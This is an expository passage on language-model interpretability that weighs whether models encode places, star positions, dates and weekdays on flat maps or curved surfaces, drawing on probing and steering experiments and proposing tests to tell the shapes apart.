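A score well above 0.56 for longitude need not rule out a globe, because the datasets contain few places near the 180° meridian and so the jump affects few of them. If places lie evenly between 120° W and 120° E, the highest possible R² on a globe rises to 0.88. Confining them to the half of the globe centred on Greenwich raises it to 0.91. Clustering in a narrow band of latitudes also raises it, because the factor cos φ then varies less. If all the places between 120° W and 120° E had the same latitude, it would be 0.95. Barenholtz's probe for longitude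 in Llama-2-7b had an R² of 0.88, which is compatible with a globe if the places are clustered enough.

### A globe probe on the same landmarks

A researcher can also train a probe to predict the three globe coordinates. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, jacob_drori (2024) did this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the world places that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected. He took the activation at the last token of each name, 70% of the way through the model, and tested the probe on a fifth of the places. The predicted positions were on average 535 miles (about 860 km) from the true ones, measured in a straight line through the Earth. He also fitted the usual latitude and longitude probe to the same model, and it reproduced the flat world map.

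Both probes can therefore succeed on the same activations, so neither score is enough to determine the shape. The globe probe's result is still evidence against the simplest flat map, in which the model encodes only latitude and longitude, in two straight directions. If places covered the Earth evenly, a linear probe on such a map could not predict x at all, and its R² over the three coordinates would be 0.52. Real landmarks are not evenly spread, but an average error of 535 miles would still be hard to reach with this map. However, the missing coordinate could also come from a sheet that bends in some other way, or from a set of country features, since a probe can give each country any position in space.

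The choice of places makes the country explanation harder to rule out. jacob_drori removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 landmarks because the model could not identify their country. The test therefore left out the places most likely to be put in the wrong country, and the reported error is probably lower than it would be for the full set. A reader commenting on the post also suggested word associations as an explanation.

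Measuring a linear probe's error by globe distance could produce a clearer map even if the model's encoding were flat, because globe distance is a fairer way to fit a flat map. Chen and colleagues got a clearer map from GPT-Neo this way and took it as a sign that the model's activations reflect the geometry of the world. But they changed only the error measure, and the probe's targets were still latitude and longitude, each predicted as a weighted sum of activations.

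### Bent sheets over the United States

Modell used the Manifold Probe, which searches for the functions that a weighted sum predicts best, to test Llama-2-7b on 17,381 places in the mainland United States, with half kept for testing. The best function was easier to read than latitude or longitude, but this is not evidence of a bend. A flat map has a straight direction for every compass bearing, and a diagonal one could be the easiest to read.

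The number of predictable functions is more informative. On a flat map, every function that a linear probe can predict is a weighted sum of latitude and longitude, so a third function uncorrelated with the first two should score zero. At every layer, Modell found three functions that were much more predictable than the rest, and he used 32 functions in his later analysis. The average activations for American places therefore very probably span more than two dimensions. As with release dates, other properties could account for some of the extra dimensions. For example, Spanish place names are more common in the south-west, so a direction for Spanish names would look like a function of position.

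After a Varimax rotation, many of the 32 functions were concentrated on single states. As with the decades, some of this comes from the rotation, since dividing the country into 32 patches makes each patch not much larger than an average state. Sharper changes at state borders than elsewhere would be better evidence that the model groups places by state. The grid of functions was fine enough to test this, with a knot roughly every 0.6 to 0.7 degrees, although the roughness penalty would blur any sharp edge.

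The Earth's roundness is unlikely to explain the extra dimensions. Across the mainland United States, the Earth's bulge accounts for only about 1% of the variance in position. We can use American places to test whether a map bends, but they are almost useless for telling a globe from a flat map.

Karkada and colleagues give a reason why a model might represent a flat map as a bent sheet. They assumed that the association between two states falls exponentially with the distance between their centres on a flat map, and computed the principal components for the 48 contiguous states. Each of the leading components varied slowly across the country, much as those for years vary slowly over a century. They found that these patterns agreed well with word vectors trained on Wikipedia, vectors from the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma, and activations from Gemma 2 2B, and they describe such maps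 as "curved sheets".

This comparison is looser than their test on months and years, because they chose the two constants in the formula by eye and judged the agreement from coloured maps. They report that the patterns hardly depend on the constants. For Gemma 2 2B they left out the first component, because it separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the others. The calculation uses only flat distances and still produces a bent sheet, so a bend in a model's map of places is not a sign that the model represents the Earth as round.

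### The sphere of the night sky

The sky is a better test than the Earth because stars and constellations lie in every direction from us. Their positions have two coordinates, declination and right ascension, which correspond to latitude and longitude. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, tested 188 objects: the 85 brightest named stars, all 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each name into 25 prompts about what lies nearby, such as "the closest constellation to X is" and "on star maps X lies beside". None of the prompts mentioned coordinates.

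They took the activation at the last token of each prompt and reduced it to its leading principal components. They fitted a linear regression from the top four or eight components to the object's position on a unit sphere, and predicted each object's position with a regression fitted to all the others. Each coordinate has at most eight weights and a constant, so this regression can impose an arrangement on the data far less easily than a probe with thousands of weights.

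The seven open models, with 32 to 235 billion parameters, were Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.3, Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral Large 2, GLM-4.5-Air and gpt-oss-120b. In all but gpt-oss-120b, R² reached 65–85% at the best layers, and the median error fell to 12–21 degrees. Random guesses would have a median error of 90 degrees.

An error of 12 to 21 degrees is about the size of a constellation, which typically has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. Even with one object left out at a time, the regression could still rely on that object's constellation. When it predicts Betelgeuse, the data still include Orion itself, its other stars and the Orion Nebula. Leaving out whole regions of the sky would be a stricter test. But 88 unrelated constellation features would span dozens of dimensions, and there would be no reason to expect the leading eight components to arrange them correctly on a sphere. Constellation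 membership therefore does not explain the layout, though it may limit the map's precision.

The result depends heavily on the prompt. With 25 general prompts, such as "the age of X is estimated to be", the top eight components contained almost no information about position, and the top 32 contained only a weak signal that faded in later layers. For places, by contrast, Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking about location made almost no difference. But they took the activation at the end of the name, whereas Berdnikov and Liokumovich took it at the end of the prompt, just before the model would name a neighbouring object. Two objects close together in the sky often have the same likely answer, so some of the sphere may be an arrangement of possible next words. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open whether its directions correspond to particular output words.

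They also found that the models can give coordinates much more precisely than the sphere suggests. When asked directly, the models that reason before answering placed most of the stars and other non-constellation objects within one degree. Even gpt-oss-120b, which had the weakest sphere, did this. A model can evidently give accurate positions without a clear sphere in its leading components. The sphere in gpt-oss-120b was even weaker with the model's own chat format, so the unfamiliar format of the prompts did not cause the failure.

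### Ruling out a flat chart of the sky

Star catalogues list positions as right ascension and declination, so a model might have learned a flat chart of those two numbers. The regression could then recover parts of the sphere from the chart, just as a flat-map probe recovers longitude from a globe. To test this, Berdnikov and Liokumovich averaged each object's activations over the prompts and computed the squared distance between every pair of objects, using the top eight components. They fitted these distances as a weighted sum of the squared differences in five coordinates: right ascension, declination and the three coordinates of the sphere.

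Squared distances suit this purpose because they add up across perpendicular directions. If the activations formed a flat chart, differences in right ascension would receive a large positive weight. They received a weight of zero or less, while the sphere's coordinates kept a clear positive weight. The test could not separate declination from its sine because the two are almost the same, so the result depends on the other coordinates.

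This is the best evidence for a closed surface in any of these studies, because right ascension jumps from 360° to 0° at a place where the sky is continuous. However, the test covered only the top eight components, so a flat chart could still exist in lower ones. It also covered only the standard chart, and a chart with its edges elsewhere would need a separate test. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also checked whether the points might form a three-dimensional map of space, with distant stars further from the centre. They found no consistent relation between a star's distance from the centre and its real distance. The clearest pattern was that constellations lay further out than stars.

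### Harmonics on the sphere

In October 2026, Storan and colleagues reanalysed the same activations and concluded that the representation "is not a sphere". They expected it to contain the finer sets of spherical harmonics as well as the first set (x, y and z).

In Mistral Large 2, the first four components belonged mostly to the first set and the next four mostly to the second, and the third set appeared after that. The first group had four components instead of three because one mainly separated stars from constellations. Five of the seven models had a similar order. Mixtral-8x22B was borderline, and gpt-oss-120b had little harmonic structure by any measure. The second set was weaker than the first but still clearly present. In Mistral Large 2, the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions was 0.92 for the first set and 0.73 for the second, compared with 0.12 and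 0.17 when Storan and colleagues shuffled the objects.

The two papers' findings are more compatible than this conclusion suggests. If the encoding contains x, y and z, each point in the sky still has its own place on a closed surface with intrinsic dimension two. The additional harmonics make that surface curve through more dimensions, as they do for the loop of months. With the first three sets at full strength (3 + 5 + 7 patterns), it would span 15 dimensions. Berdnikov and Liokumovich used x, y and z as their target, so their regression could only recover the first set. A good score for a round sphere therefore doesn't prove that the encoding spans only three dimensions, just as a good score for the year doesn't prove that the encoding of years spans only one.

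Harmonics help a linear probe read longitude from a globe, just as they help one read the month's number from a loop. On a plain globe with evenly spread places, the best R² for longitude is 0.56. It rises to 0.69 if the encoding includes the second set of harmonics, and to 0.77 if it also includes the third. Adding harmonics can therefore make a globe seem flatter when judged by a linear probe's R².

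The harmonic description leaves much of the structure unexplained. The true angle between two objects accounted for 49% of the variation in how similar their activations were in Mistral Large 2, 58% in Qwen3-235B and 7% in gpt-oss-120b. Any similarity that depends only on this angle would produce harmonics, so finding them does not show how the models learned the arrangement. Storan and colleagues compared the patterns with shuffled objects, not with waves on a flat chart, so the evidence against a chart still comes from the earlier comparison of distances.

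To look for the source of the pattern, they counted which objects appear close together in four old astronomy books totaling 131,000 tokens. The leading components of the counts placed 39 objects on the sphere with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. They had chosen these four from 24 books because pairs that appeared together in them tended to be close in the sky, so some agreement is unsurprising. The result still shows that ordinary descriptions of the sky can contain enough information for a rough sphere. In a general sample of Wikipedia 130 times as large, appearing together had almost no relation to closeness in the sky, partly because many star names have other meanings there.

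### A first of what kind?

Berdnikov and Liokumovich say that, to their knowledge, the sky sphere is the first curved, irreducible feature with more than one intrinsic dimension found in a language model. They describe earlier discoveries as either flat, such as Gurnee and Tegmark's maps, or one-dimensional, such as the circle of months.

That list leaves out some similar earlier work. Karkada and colleagues had already described curved sheets, which have intrinsic dimension two, for the American states. The globe probe of 2024 had read the same kind of coordinates from a model almost two years earlier, though without any test against a flat map. It is also unclear whether the encoding behind Gurnee and Tegmark's maps is flat, because a probe for latitude and longitude can only draw a flat map, whatever the encoding's shape. It seems more defensible to claim only that the sky sphere may be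 the first closed surface in a language model that researchers have tested against a flat alternative.

### Checks that separate the shapes

For places on Earth, a researcher can start with the errors of an ordinary linear probe for longitude. If the places are spread evenly over a globe, the best such probe predicts a longitude of 135° × cos φ sin λ, where φ is the true latitude and λ the true longitude. Its predictions fall back towards zero near the 180° meridian, so it puts a place on the equator at 170° E at only 23° E. They also shrink towards the poles: at 90° E, the prediction is 135° on the equator but 68° at 60° N. A flat map would produce neither pattern. With real places the exact numbers will differ, so the researcher should fit the same probe to the dataset's true globe coordinates and compare the two sets of errors.

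Another check is to move the jump in longitude from the Pacific to Greenwich by counting eastwards from 0° to 360°. This doesn't change the score on a globe with evenly spread places, but the score drops sharply on a flat map with its edges in the Pacific.

| Encoding, evenly spread places | R² for latitude | Longitude, jump at 180° | Longitude, jump at Greenwich | Globe coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
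| Flat map, edges at 180° | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Globe | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Globe with second set of harmonics | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Globe with second and third sets | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1 |

This check is much less decisive when the places are clustered. For places spread between 120° W and 120° E, moving the jump in longitude to Greenwich lowers R² from 1 to 0.48 on the flat map and from 0.88 to 0.58 on the globe. Noise could easily hide the remaining difference. A sheet that bends through many dimensions could also score well with the jump in either position.

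Pairs of neighbours on opposite sides of the 180° meridian are a more direct test. Fiji is at about 178° E and Samoa at about 172° W, so they are ten degrees of longitude apart on a globe and 350 on a flat map. If their activations are about as close as those of other islands at the same distance, that would be evidence against the flat map, although texts often mention Fiji and Samoa together, and a feature for the South Pacific would also bring them close. Anadyr in Russia and Nome in Alaska are a useful second pair because they are only about 800 km apart, but country features would push their activations apart.

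The most thorough check is to repeat the distance comparison from the sky study with cities, using distances between activations instead of a probe's predictions. Chen and colleagues did something similar with 100 countries, comparing the distances between them in GPT-Neo with distances over the Earth's surface. The average rank correlation was about 0.21, which is weak, and they did not test flat-map distances. Flat-map and surface distances agree for most pairs of cities, so the result will depend mainly on pairs on opposite sides of the Pacific. Over the Earth's surface, Tokyo is slightly closer to Los Angeles than to London, at roughly 8,800 km against 9,600 km, but on a flat map of latitude and longitude, Los Angeles is almost twice as far from Tokyo as London is.

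## Testing whether the model uses the line or the curve

A linear probe can read a song's release date from layers where changing the encoded date no longer affects the model's answers. In Llama-2-7b, the scores of Modell's probes stay roughly level through the second half of the 32 layers. When he altered the encoded date at the last token of each title while the model ran, the changes worked best at layers 8 and 14, lost most of their effect after layer 15 and had none by layer 20. By that depth the model has probably passed the date on to later tokens, which it uses to write its answer, and no longer uses the information that the probe finds at the title.

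### What a fair comparison needs

If an edit changes the year a model gives, later layers must respond to something in the edited direction. This leaves open whether they respond to a position on a line or on a curve, because short steps along the two nearly coincide. On the half circle used earlier, with the years 1900 to 2000 on an arc of radius one, a straight step from one year to another leaves the arc by the following distances. (Figures here without a named source are again direct calculations.)

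| Move | Length of the straight step | Distance from the arc at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 1980 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 1950 to 1975 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 1950 to 2000 | 1.41 | 0.29 |
| 1900 to 2000 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

A ten-year step is too short to show whether the model uses the line or the curve, but a straight step across the whole century passes through the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every year.

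The probe's direction differs from these straight lines. It is parallel to the arc at 1950, but at 72 degrees to it by 1990 and perpendicular by 2000, so adding it to the activation for a song from the 1990s mostly moves the activation off the arc.

If later layers use only the position along the probe's direction, a straight step in that direction should change the answer at least as much as an equally long step along the arc, which goes partly sideways. If those layers also use the other coordinate, the straight step should do worse, and the gap should widen as the steps get longer. The two edits need to be equally long because a large enough push in almost any direction can disturb the output. They should also be made at the same layer and token and change the same number of components, because replacing more of the activation destroys more of the other information about the song.

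### Edits along a straight direction

Gurnee and Tegmark made the simplest edit of this kind by changing the activation of a single neuron. Each neuron in a transformer layer adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so changing one neuron moves the residual stream along a straight line. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose input or output weights were similar to the probe's direction. The activation of one, L19.3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7b, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

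Gurnee and Tegmark then gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended in "was written in 19", so that the next digit set the decade. They held the layer 19 neuron at the same value on every token, and changing that value changed the predicted digit for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book. Modell's edits had little effect that late, but they changed only the title's last token, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark changed every token, including the one from which the model predicts the decade.

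Their other test makes the neuron look less like a pure date signal. They set it to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles and listed the ten predictions that worsened most. Only two were digits of a year, and most of the others were parts of album or song titles. For one of the "space neurons", all ten were in passages about climate. The model may use date and place information from these neurons to narrow down titles and climates, or the neurons may respond to something that correlates with date and place.

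Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, edited more quantities: years of birth and death, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each, they took 1,000 well-known people or places and asked the model for the value. They then used partial least squares regression to find directions in the activations that vary together with the model's own answer, right or wrong. For birth years in Llama-2-13b, seven such directions predicted the answers with an R² of 0.91.

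To test whether the directions affect the model's answers, they added multiples of one direction at a time to the activation and asked the question again. The table shows the birth years that Llama-2-13b gave for the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902. The largest edit they made is 1.

| Edit | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 4 | Direction 5 | Direction 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
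| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1858 | 1880 | 1906 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1902 | 1887 | 1882 | 1901 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| +0.4 | 1932 | 1930 | 1958 | 1957 | 1902 |
| +1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 1980 | 2012 | 1929 |
| Rank correlation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Larger edits mostly gave later years, but the changes were far from proportional to the edits. An edit of −0.4 along the first direction moved Popper's birth back by nearly three centuries. The answers for the population of the German town Zittau rose from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, yet the rank correlation was 0.98.

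The table is compatible with a linear readout. If later layers compute a single weighted sum, every direction with some weight in that sum will shift the model's answer for Popper's birth year, so finding several such directions doesn't show that the model uses several coordinates.

Heinzerling and Inui's experiment is weaker evidence that the encoding itself is straight. They call a representation linear only if the activations for any two values differ by a multiple of one fixed vector, but their experiment tests artificial points along a chosen direction and does not show whether real birth years lie along it. A half-circle encoding would also pass this test if later layers read its sine coordinate. Their regressions also needed two to six dimensions to reach 95% of their best R², and they use the word "direction" for any low-dimensional subspace.

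The main example for coordinates is an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who moved cities' predicted locations and changed how often the model named the right country. A country covers a large area, so equally long steps across a flat map and a bent sheet would often end in the same country. The result supports the claim that the model uses spatial information, but it doesn't distinguish a flat encoding from a curved one.

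*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes a circuit, a set of connected components, that performs "greater than" comparisons on years in GPT-2. The circuit's existence doesn't show whether the model uses a line or a curve, because the comparison relies on the order of the years, which a line and an open curve can both supply. To favour years after 1932, a layer needs only a threshold and a number that rises with the year, such as a position on a line or the sine coordinate of a half circle. A circuit that favoured years close to 1932 would be more informative, since closeness is harder to read from a line than from a curve.

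### Steering release dates with the Manifold Probe

Modell steered release dates with the curve that his Manifold Probe estimates, keeping the probe's three most predictable functions at each layer. He prompted Llama-2-7b to complete a statement of the release date of each of 1,400 songs, films and books not used to fit the probe, 200 from each decade. For each layer and each target year from 1950 to 2020, he multiplied the curve's point for that year by 100 and added it to the activation of the title's last token. He measured success as the probability that the model gave a year within two years of the target.

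A model that ignored the edits and always gave the correct date would score about 7%, because only five of the 70 or so targets lie within two years of any given date. At the better layers, the edited runs scored higher than the unedited ones, though the gain depended heavily on the target year. Modell calls this "some success". The edits had little effect on whether the model answered with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s, so the higher scores did not come simply from damaging the model.

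Modell compared his steered runs only with unedited runs and did not steer along a straight line. The space spanned by his three functions includes the straight direction for the year, because the most predictable function is almost identical to the year. The improvement over unedited runs could come partly or wholly from that direction.

The probe measures each point of the curve as a step from the average activation. If we take its definitions literally, the edit adds 100 times that step, which puts the activation far outside the curve, in the target year's direction from the average. The experiment therefore tests directions from the average more than movement along the curve.

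This may strengthen the case for more than one dimension. A straight line through the centre has only two directions, earlier and later, so steering this hard along it should push most answers towards one end of the range. In Modell's plots, the completions instead at least partly follow the target year along a diagonal. An easy control would be to keep only the function closest to the year and rescale each edit to the length of the corresponding edit on the curve.

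### The curve against a straight line

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares steering along a line with steering along a curve, although not for years or coordinates. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, along either the curve or a straight line.

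When the edits followed the curve from one weekday to another, the model's probability passed through the days in between, but on the straight line it jumped between days that were not neighbours. Each path's score was the sum of the distances between its outputs and those the model produces without edits, so a lower score means more natural outputs.

A second experiment worked backwards from the outputs to the activations. An optimiser started from a straight path and searched for activations that would make the outputs pass naturally through the values in between. R² then measured how closely the resulting path followed the fitted curve.

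| Task | Total deviation: curve | Total deviation: straight line | R² with the curve: optimised path | R² with the curve: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The straight path deviated 2.6 to 3.0 times as much as the curved one, but the two edits differed in size. Steering along the curve replaced 64 principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation. Steering along the straight line replaced the entire activation with a mixture of averages, which also erased any other information from the prompt. Some of the extra deviation may come from that loss.

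The scoring also favours the curve, because a path scores higher if it visits the values in between, and the curve passes exactly through the average activation for each of them. For ages there are 91 such averages, from 10 to 100, so steering along the curve is close to inserting one real average after another. The backwards experiment avoids the first problem, because the optimiser could change only 32 components and did not have to stay on the curve. I think this is the better evidence, although it was weakest for ages, the task most like years.

 

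The curve for ages bends sharply. Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances between activations with distances between the corresponding outputs. For ages, the correlation was 0.999 when they measured distance along the curve, but only 0.36 when they measured it in a straight line.

### Points between known values

A smooth curve through the seven weekdays includes many points that don't correspond to any weekday. Gupta and colleagues found seven stable positions on the circle, which they take as evidence of seven separate states with nothing meaningful in between.

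One experiment used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and moved the activation of the weekday token around the circle at layer 2. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small movement affected a later layer 3.7 times as much when the activation was between two weekdays' positions on the circle as when it was at a weekday's position. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model with the curve of twentieth-century years.

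At layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered, the response was much smoother. Gupta and colleagues argue that this close to the output, changing the activation almost directly changes the answer probabilities. A smooth response there is weak evidence of how the model represents weekdays in earlier layers.

They also ran a test with edits of equal length, and this test would be a good model for work on years. If the space between Tuesday and Wednesday encoded the time of day, moving through it should change the hour the model predicts after "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by about a minute. An equally long step off the circle, along the direction that separates "late" from "early", made the prediction 1.1 hours later, and the opposite step made it 1.8 hours earlier. A random step of that length had almost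 no effect.

For sentences that gave two possible days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved towards the centre of the circle as the two days became equally likely. They stayed close to the direction of one day or the other, so they did not fill the gaps between days on the circle either.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge limits to the case for separate states. The probabilities of the weekday names account for much of the step-like pattern, though some of it remains without them. It is also uncertain whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations that a model normally produces. And separate states are especially likely for weekdays because there are only seven of them.

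### Base-10 addition behind months and weekdays

A model can also represent the months as a circle without using that circle to calculate. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" It found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating August six places around the circle.

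The researchers first located the calculation by swapping small parts of the activation between prompts. Swapping the part that held the starting month changed the answer as predicted more than 95% of the time when done at the last token, just before the feed-forward neurons of layer 18. Just after those neurons, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping the part that held the result worked instead. The model therefore combines the two inputs in that layer. But a probe could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

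Swaps between month questions and ordinary addition showed that the model computes an intermediate number. Inserting the result part of "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February". Inserting the result part of "six months after August" into an addition prompt made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Swaps into addition prompts gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 9 and 21 for September, also led to different numbers, so the model had not yet converted the sum to a month.

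This is evidence that the model doesn't use the month circle in the calculation, but it isn't evidence for a straight line. The model's representations of the sums also have circular components, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for these components on ordinary addition, then used them to steer the model towards a different sum on questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers shifted accordingly. But they had to scale the components to ten times their natural size, which they take as a sign that these components alone may not fully override later computation.

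The results from Llama-3.1-8B are consistent because they concern different layers. The model adds the numbers around layer 18, and a circle representing the answer appears a few layers later. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, when the answer is already on that circle and only has to reach the output. Their edits can therefore change the answer smoothly even though the model did not use the circle to compute it.

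### From weekdays to years and places

How much of this applies to years depends on the task. A question such as "what year is twelve years after 1987?" also requires addition, so a model might well use the same mechanism. This is a guess, because Feucht and colleagues tested addition only with numbers up to 100. Recalling when a song came out requires no addition, so their findings give little reason to doubt that a model could use a curve for release dates.

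The finding of separate weekday states carries over less easily to release dates, which take far more values and whose activations may overlap for neighbouring years. Modell fitted his curve to titles from the whole range of target years, so his experiment doesn't settle whether release dates also have separate states. A researcher could leave out every title from the 1970s, fit the curve to the rest and steer the model towards 1975. If the model then answered with years around 1975, that would show it can use points between the known values.

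For places, the closest comparison of straight and curved steering used an invented map. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned ordinary words to the points of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long random walk across it, from which it could infer which words were neighbours. Steering along a curved sheet fitted to the activations moved the model's predictions along one axis of the grid without changing their position on the other. Steering in a straight line again made the predictions jump. The result shows that a curved sheet can guide predictions about position. But the model had learned this grid from the prompt, so the test leaves open whether it uses such a sheet for real geography.

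Real cities would allow a sharper test, because the midpoint between two cities can be in different places on a flat map and on a globe. On a flat map of latitude and longitude, the point halfway between Tokyo and Los Angeles is on the coast of Tunisia. On a globe, it is in the North Pacific, south of the Aleutian Islands. A researcher could steer the activation for Tokyo halfway towards the one for Los Angeles, then ask the model which places are nearby.
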